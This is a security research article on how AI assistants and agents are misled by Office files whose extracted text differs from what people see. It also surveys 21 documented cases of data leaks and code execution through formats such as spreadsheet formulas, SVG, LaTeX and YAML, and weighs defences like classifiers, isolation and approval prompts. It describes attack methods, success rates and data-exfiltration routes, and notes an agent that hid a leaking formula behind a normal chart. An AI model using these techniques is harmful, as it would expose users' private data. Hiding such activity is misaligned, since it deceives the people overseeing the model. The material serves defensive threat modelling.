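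Reading a file is therefore often safer than opening it. But an extractor can pass hidden instructions to the model, and it can also give the model different content from what a person sees.

### The million-dollar cell

Li illustrates the problem with a budget whose total, in cell B9, is stored as 1,000,000. Excel displays it as $1,000 because the cell's number format ends with a comma, which scales the displayed number down by a factor of a thousand. Companies often use such formats to present figures in thousands.

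The file keeps these two facts in different places. The cell contains 1,000,000 and a style number, and a separate list of styles contains the format. A tool that reads only the cell never learns about the division:

| Who or what reads the total | Result |
|---|---|
| a person looking at the sheet in Excel | $1,000 |
| Apache Tika | $1,000 |
| markitdown, openpyxl, pandas, Unstructured, calamine and Docling | 1,000,000 |

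A manager might approve the budget after looking at it in Excel, and an agent might then report or act on a total a thousand times larger. Clicking on the cell would normally show the stored number in the formula bar, but few people check every cell.

Li then looked for such differences systematically in ten widely used extractors. Li first analysed the source code of the underlying libraries to identify the places in an Office file where they could find text. Li put a unique marker in each place, ran the extractors on the files and searched their output for the markers. In 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, the extractor returned text that is normally invisible, such as hidden rows or a presenter's notes. In the other 12, it left out visible text, such as a Word document's footers. The budget cell is a further problem, since the extractors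 do return its content, but in a different form.

### Five attacks on eight systems

Li built five attacks from these differences and tested them on four chat assistants (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot) and four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and GitHub's Copilot CLI). Li tried each attack ten times on each system, with an ordinary request such as to summarise the file. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

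| What a person sees | What the extracted text can contain | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| a total of $1,000 | a total of 1,000,000 | 70 |
| a report with no security certification | a claim of certification, from hidden text | 52 |
| "authorized" | "unauthorized", because of a hidden prefix | 49 |
| a pressure limit in the page footer | no pressure limit | 46 |
| "Contractor indemnifies Client" on a slide | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 40 |

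These attacks mislead the model without running a formula, macro or script, or exploiting a bug in the extractor. The files also contain no instructions to the model, so they are not prompt injections. A malware scanner or a filter for hidden instructions would not detect them.

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and every system failed all ten trials of at least one attack. Li used only a few documents per attack and designed them to mislead, so the percentage is not an estimate of risk in ordinary use.

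Results differed widely between products from the same company. The attacks succeeded in 80% of trials with Claude's chat assistant but 24% with Claude Code, and in 100% with Gemini but 22% with Google's Antigravity. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, which let them notice a footer or a hidden word. Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard extraction and failed in more than 80% of trials. Careful inspection still missed some problems, and Claude Code reported the wrong total every time.

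To check that the extracted text caused the errors, Li gave three models only that text and a question about it. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each reported the total as 1,000,000 in all ten trials. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, and they matched because the extractor had left the division out of those too. A better model would not have helped much, since nothing in the text indicated an error.

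### When the formula has not run

Liu and colleagues published a study of the same gap in August 2026, three months before Li. One of their examples shows that an agent can also go wrong because a formula did not run. Excel stores each formula's last result beside the formula, so that other programs can show the number without calculating it. In the example, someone has replaced the stored result with a false one, 92,874. Excel recalculates the formula when the file opens and shows the correct figure, 57,299, but an extractor returns the stored 92,874.

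All eight spreadsheet tools in the study returned the false figure, including LibreOffice, which can calculate formulas but evidently did not when it converted this file. An agent can avoid the error by recalculating the workbook before reading it, but this also runs every other formula in the file.

Liu and colleagues had a language model search the specification of the Office formats for features that another program might read differently from Office. They confirmed 21 such features, 12 of them in Excel, and put each one into ten documents based on real financial reports. In 8,400 trials, models from four companies, which received the files directly through an API, repeated the false content 48% to 76% of the time. Seven web chatbots repeated it 52% to 76% of the time. When the researchers removed the false content from the documents, it appeared in none of 840 answers.

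This study too traces the errors mainly to how a system reads files. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, three Claude models of very different ability, were misled by the same 16 features because they all used the same document skill. The version of a tool can also matter. Pandoc 3.8.3 left out a text box placed outside the visible page, but version 3.10 included it.

The two studies got different results from Apache Tika, the only spreadsheet extractor in Li's test that got the $1,000 right. Liu and colleagues used a different number format, which displays fixed text in place of the stored number, and Tika returned the stored number, as every other tool did. So a developer can't solve the problem by picking an extractor that did well on one example.

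Blocking files that contain these features would not work either, because ordinary documents use them too. Li found number formats that materially change the displayed value in 7% of 917 real spreadsheets, and speaker notes in 71% of 312 presentations.

### Seeing what the person sees

A system that looks at the finished page avoids most of these errors. Li also tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models. Grok 4.6 resisted all five attacks there because it used an image of the page as well as the extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used only the text and failed every trial.

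But to make such a picture, a system needs a program that can display the file, which is the kind of software that extraction avoids. Li's proposed defence, Prism, tries to limit this dependence by applying the published display rules of the Office formats directly to the file. It can work out that B9 shows $1,000 without opening Excel, and it takes about half a millisecond per document. In a test with 28 new misleading documents, it recovered what a person would see in all of them. In a separate test, text half a point high got past it.

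The published rules do not determine some things, such as the order in which a person would read the text boxes on a slide. For those cases, Prism displays the document in LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look and has a vision model read both pictures, which takes about 12 seconds. In Li's sample of real files, about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contained text boxes or drawings that might need this step. An agent that needs to read slides as a person sees them will therefore nearly always have to open them in such a program.

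## What the cases share and what they imply for agent threat models

A program that displays a stranger's slides may also run code in them, as TeX engines and Ghostscript have done with other files. The harm depends on how the file arrived and what the program can access. Security engineers record such facts in a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, how they could get in and what they could do there. The table describes 21 documented cases in those terms. The first seven involved ordinary software, and the other 14 involved AI products.

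| Case | Where the attacker's text entered | What executed it, and with whose rights | What it reached | What the user had to do | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX previewers, 2010 | a formula or document typed into a website | TeX engine, as the website | files on the server | nothing | stricter settings, or closing the previewer |
| Indico, 2026 | a conference abstract | TeX engine, as Indico | server files, then any code | nothing | a new version and a container |
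| Ghostscript, 2024 | a PostScript or EPS file | Ghostscript, as the account that started it | any program that account could start | nothing, or open a document | version 10.03.1 |
| Rails image uploads, 2026 | an uploaded SVG | ImageMagick, as the website | files on the server | nothing | a stricter ImageMagick policy |
| CSV exports, 2017 | a text field in a business application | Excel or Google Sheets, as the person opening the export | other cells and sheets, or programs | open the file and accept any warning | DDE off by default, and a banner in Sheets |
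| Office macros, 1995 to 2022 | an emailed document | Office, as the reader | whatever the reader could reach | open the file, and later click a button | a default block on downloaded files |
| Rails YAML, 2013 | a web request | Ruby's YAML loader, as the website | any code on the server | nothing | no YAML inside XML by default |
| ChatGPT pictures, 2023 | text copied from a web page | the browser, as the user | data from the chat | paste the text | mitigation from December 2023 |
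| Cursor diagrams, 2025 | a comment in a code file | Cursor, as the user | user details and secret keys | ask for an explanation | a block on outside pictures, in two rounds |
| Copilot diagrams, 2025 | hidden text in a workbook | the browser, as the user | recent emails | ask for a summary, then click | no links in diagrams |
| Copilot search, 2026 | a query inside a link | the browser, then Bing | an email's title | click the link | a fix by Microsoft |
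| Claude for Excel, 2025 | hidden text in a pasted table | Excel, as the user | the workbook's figures | ask for a visualization and approve the edit | a warning that shows the formula |
| Ramp's Sheets AI, 2026 | hidden text in an imported table | Ramp's spreadsheet, as the user | confidential figures | ask for a comparison | a fix by Ramp, details unknown |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets, 2026 | hidden text in an imported table | Google's servers, with the user's permissions | 12 workbooks | ask for help with the table | no more script writing |
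| ChatGPT drawings, 2025 | SVG code in a shared chat | the browser, as the viewer | the page, and perhaps the account | open a chat link | not described |
| Open WebUI drawings, 2026 | profile pictures and an edited reply | the browser, as the viewer | the viewer's login token | open the picture or chat | checks on each route in turn |
| Open WebUI diagrams, 2026 | a text file | the browser, as the viewer | the viewer's account | preview the file and click | version 0.9.6 |
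| PraisonAI agent definitions, 2026 | an uploaded YAML file | YAML loader, as the server | any code, if the flaw worked | nothing | version 4.5.115 |
| PraisonAI workflow files, 2026 | a shared YAML file | PraisonAI, as the operator | any command | run the workflow | version 4.5.139 |
| PraisonAI tool modules, 2026 | a path in a YAML file | PraisonAI, as the operator | the code at that path | load the file | version 4.6.38 |
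| docling-core, 2026 | a saved YAML document | an old PyYAML loader, as the application | any code | load the file | a safe loader |

The table leaves out the Excel flaw that could make Copilot Agent mode leak data, because Microsoft has not described the route.

### Three patterns

The LaTeX previewers, Indico, Ghostscript and Rails' image handling all failed when a tool executed a file that a stranger had supplied. An agent is exposed in the same way whenever it compiles a paper or crops a picture with one of those tools, even if its model and its user do nothing wrong. None of the 14 AI cases involves this kind of failure, so the evidence for agents comes by analogy from web applications. The analogy is close because a TeX engine runs a document the same way whoever starts it. The main difference is that some agents already work in a container.

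In seven cases, an attacker's text led an AI product to write active content that another program ran. These are the ChatGPT picture leak, Cursor, both Copilot cases, Claude for Excel, Ramp and ChatGPT for Google Sheets. The text usually arrived as ordinary words in a table or a comment, so a scan of the incoming file for macros or suspicious formulas would have missed it. The model turned those words into a formula, a diagram or a script, which ran with the user's permissions in a program the user trusted.

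In PraisonAI's three flaws and the one in docling-core, the software around the model loaded a hostile YAML file and acted on it, so a model that resisted every hidden instruction would have made no difference.

The other three cases, ChatGPT's drawings and the two in Open WebUI, are ordinary web flaws in chat programs. In each, the site displayed a stranger's drawing or diagram as part of its own pages, and the browser ran the code inside it. They belong in an agent's threat model mainly because of what the viewer's account can do, such as creating tools that run on the server.

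### Computing power and reach

The 14 AI cases are a fair test of whether formats become dangerous when they become Turing-complete, because each case needed something specific from the format or the program that ran it.

| What the attack needed | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| one request to an outside address | ChatGPT pictures, Cursor, both Copilot cases, Claude for Excel, Ramp | 6 |
| a few steps of ordinary code | Open WebUI drawings and diagrams, PraisonAI's three flaws, docling-core | 6 |
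| code that repeats and makes decisions | ChatGPT for Google Sheets | 1 |
| markup on a page | ChatGPT drawings | 1 |

Only the attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets used general computation, and only to increase the number of stolen workbooks from one to 12. The six attacks in the second row also gave the attacker a general-purpose language, which would bring a looser count to seven, but reading a login token and sending it to a server doesn't require a loop. Those six attacks were serious because the browser held the token or because PraisonAI ran commands with its operator's rights.

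The count is biased because researchers tend to demonstrate the simplest attack that proves a flaw, while a criminal with the same access might write something more elaborate. The formats themselves still support the same conclusion. YAML files have let strangers run code without a loop, and neither IMAGE attack needed LAMBDA.

A good argument for still blaming Turing-completeness is that general computation prevents a checker from fully vetting files in advance. If a format cannot compute much, a checker can work out everything a file will do and reject harmful files. Rice's theorem rules that out for TeX, macros and scripts, which is partly why the LaTeX filters failed.

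Undecidability explains the TeX failures well but not most of the others. For example, ImageMagick's policies missed some formats that ImageMagick passes to Ghostscript, and Open WebUI's developers left some upload routes unchecked.

When a language model writes a file, the format does not need to compute, because the model has already done so. Claude summarised the workbook and wrote the summary into the web address. Copilot encoded the emails before it drew the login button. A checker looking at Claude's formula would have found one function and one address, with nothing left to calculate. The checker then has to decide whether the words in an address are private, which it cannot determine from the properties of the formula language.

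A threat model needs separate entries for a format's computing power and its reach. Computing power determines how far anyone can trust a check made before the file runs, and if that check is wrong, the damage depends on the format's reach.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Of the 21 cases, only the Office macros, the Rails YAML flaw and the 2024 Ghostscript flaw have reports of real attacks, and the Ghostscript report rests on one developer's account. The other 18, including all 14 AI cases, are researchers' demonstrations or disclosed flaws without a known victim.

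This is only weak evidence that the AI flaws are harmless, because a leak through a one-pixel picture leaves little for a victim to notice. In some tests, Claude for Excel also replaced the leaking formula with a normal chart.

Larger datasets have the same difficulty. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP compared a vote among practitioners with 7,714 recorded incidents for its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. That may be right, but the record would look much the same if few attackers had tried prompt injection. The incidents also came from vulnerability databases, which record flaws better than they record victims.

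### How the defences held up

Filters failed repeatedly, in the LaTeX previewers, in Indico and in ImageMagick's policies. Vendors of prompt injection filters often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls that "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

Newer results are better. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated classifier reviews each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

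There are two reasons for caution about that result. First, if the ten runs of a scenario tend to end alike, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than 720, and no successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%. Second, the models themselves provided most of the protection. With no classifier and no prompts, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

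In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. Willison worries about a malicious software package whose instructions look like a normal step in running the tests, so a classifier would have little reason to block them.

Safe subsets, such as MathTran's commands and PyYAML's `safe_load`, did better than filters. Users lose some features with a subset, and it protects only the step where it applies, so `safe_load` would not have stopped PraisonAI's workflow commands from running.

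Isolation protected ScribTeX without restricting the language at all, and Indico's developers eventually made a container compulsory. Cutting off the network completely is much stronger than allowing a list of approved sites, because somebody has to get every entry on the list right. Besides Bing's part in the Copilot leak, Willison collects several other failures:

- Salesforce's AI agent could load pictures from a domain that had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data.
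- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor got it to upload the user's files there, into an account that the attacker controlled.
- The browser in Google's Antigravity could visit a site that lets anybody collect and read incoming requests.

Claude's tool for fetching web pages was stricter and could open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a previously fetched page had linked to. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter, so that Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

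Even complete isolation has limits, since a LaTeX package can hide data in the finished PDF. Trusted software outside a sandbox may later run files that an agent wrote inside it, as Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports.

Vendors ended most of the leaks by removing a capability. Willison found the same in a longer list of products, where vendors usually blocked the route by which data got out and left the model as easy to mislead as before. But each removal blocks only one route. Cursor needed two rounds to block external images, and attackers switched to other file types when Microsoft announced its block on macros.

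OpenAI now offers a broader version as an optional ChatGPT setting. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and network access for code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel. ChatGPT may also stop showing pictures in its replies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting disables these features "deterministically", so no model has to judge whether a request is safe. OpenAI does not promise that leaks are impossible. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and the setting does not change what OpenAI's coding agent Codex can contact. Willison approved of the design but noted what its existence implies about ChatGPT's default settings.

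Showing the active content to the user worked badly whenever the user had a reason to say yes. In Anthropic's auto mode study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught just six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped slightly under 90%.

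The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing approval prompts. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, which suggests they have the same habit. They are more careful with larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A warning that appears only when a formula would contact an outside server might get more attention than routine prompts, but the study did not test formulas.

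The most reliable defences did not depend on anyone recognising an attack. An agent's designers should therefore first decide which interpreters to remove, which to isolate and which to restrict to a safe subset, then use filters and prompts to reduce the remaining risk.

### What to record for each format

A threat model for an agent usually starts with the agent's tools. It also needs an entry for each format the agent handles, because the same tool can be harmless with one file and run untrusted code from another. Each entry should cover both the files the agent reads and the files it writes.

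| Format | Programs that may run it | Reach to record | What can change the answer | Lower-risk choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeX and LaTeX | TeX engine | files the account can read, shell commands | `-shell-escape`, style files, the bibliography | read the source as text, or compile in a container that holds only the paper |
| PostScript and EPS | Ghostscript, often through an image library | `/tmp`, and any program if SAFER fails | Ghostscript's version, ImageMagick's policy | remove Ghostscript or block the formats |
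| SVG and Mermaid | browser or chat window | the viewer's account, outside addresses | inline or `img`, content security policy, Mermaid's setting | show the code, or convert to PNG in isolation |
| Spreadsheet formulas | Excel, Google Sheets, LibreOffice | other cells and sheets, web addresses | earlier approvals, trusted folders, administrators' limits | read stored values, and write outside text as text cells |
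| Office macros and Apps Script | Office, LibreOffice, Google's servers | the reader's computer, the user's spreadsheets | the Mark of the Web, permissions already granted | extract the text, and give the agent no way to write scripts |
| YAML | the loader, then any program that acts on the values | whatever that program can do | the loader and its version, fields that hold commands | a safe loader, and a person's review of shared files |

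The programs in the second column are the easiest to miss, because a developer listing an agent's tools would write down Pillow but not Ghostscript. The list also needs dated versions, since TeX Live removed a setting that had protected ScribTeX, and docling-core was safe or unsafe depending on the installed version of PyYAML.

For files the agent writes, the entry should name the people and programs that will open them and the rights each one has. For files it reads, the lower-risk choice is usually to use an extractor, which can give the model different content from what a person sees. The entry should therefore also record which extractor the agent uses and what that extractor leaves out, such as number formats or footers.

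### Current guidance

OWASP publishes separate lists of risks for applications that contain a language model and for agents. In the 2025 list for applications, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is the entry closest to the cases where a model wrote the harmful content. It covers software that passes a model's output to another program without checking it. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user, encode its output for the place where it will appear, and use a strict content security policy. The examples involve browsers, command lines, databases, file paths and email templates. They don't include spreadsheet cells, though the same principle applies.

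OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest fall of any entry, even though OWASP extended it to cover programs that automatically fetch outside material named in a model's output. Most of the six leaks that needed a single request involved this kind of automatic fetching. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, but a team that works down the list in order will still reach this one last.

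OWASP (2025) published its first list of security risks for agents in December 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, briefly defines its entries. "Unexpected Code Execution" includes unsafe code generation, deserialization and shell commands that hostile input triggers. "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" covers tools and prompts that an agent loads from others, and "Agent Goal Hijack" covers instructions hidden in documents.

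| Pattern | OWASP's 2025 application list | OWASP's agent list | Willison's lethal trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tool executes a stranger's file | no close match | Unexpected Code Execution, in part | not covered if the model never reads the file |
| the AI writes active content that another program runs | Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling | Agent Goal Hijack, Unexpected Code Execution | covered when the harm is a leak |
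| the agent's software loads a hostile settings file | Supply Chain, loosely | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution | not covered |

The agent list fits these cases better, particularly the YAML ones. Its advice on code execution mostly concerns the agent's own machine. *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, developer Velida's guide to OWASP's seven guidelines, quotes recommendations to run code in containers with limited network access, never run it as administrator, and put checks between generating code and executing it. Ramp's agent had no such check when PromptArmor tested it, and the check in Claude for Excel was an approval prompt that did not show the formula. OWASP also recommends human approval for riskier actions, but Anthropic's study gives reason to treat approval as a last resort.

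Both projects now assume that hidden instructions will sometimes work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's advice to design the system around the model on that assumption and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

The lethal trifecta is a quicker test. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an agent is open to data theft when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. He advises users who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three together. The test fits all seven cases in which an AI product wrote the active content, since all seven were leaks. It is simple enough for non-specialists to use, but it was not meant to cover a TeX file that takes over a server or a workflow file that deletes a folder.

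The test can also mislead a designer who applies it only to the agent. Suppose an agent sorts customers' comments into a .csv file inside a container with no network connection. The agent passes the test because it cannot communicate with anybody. But the manager who opens the file in Google Sheets has a network connection and access to other spreadsheets, and may have clicked "Allow access" in that spreadsheet months ago. If a customer typed a formula as a comment, all three conditions are then met. Willison's description allows for this, since it counts a picture that loads or a link that a user clicks as communication. A designer has to apply the test again to each program that will open what the agent writes.
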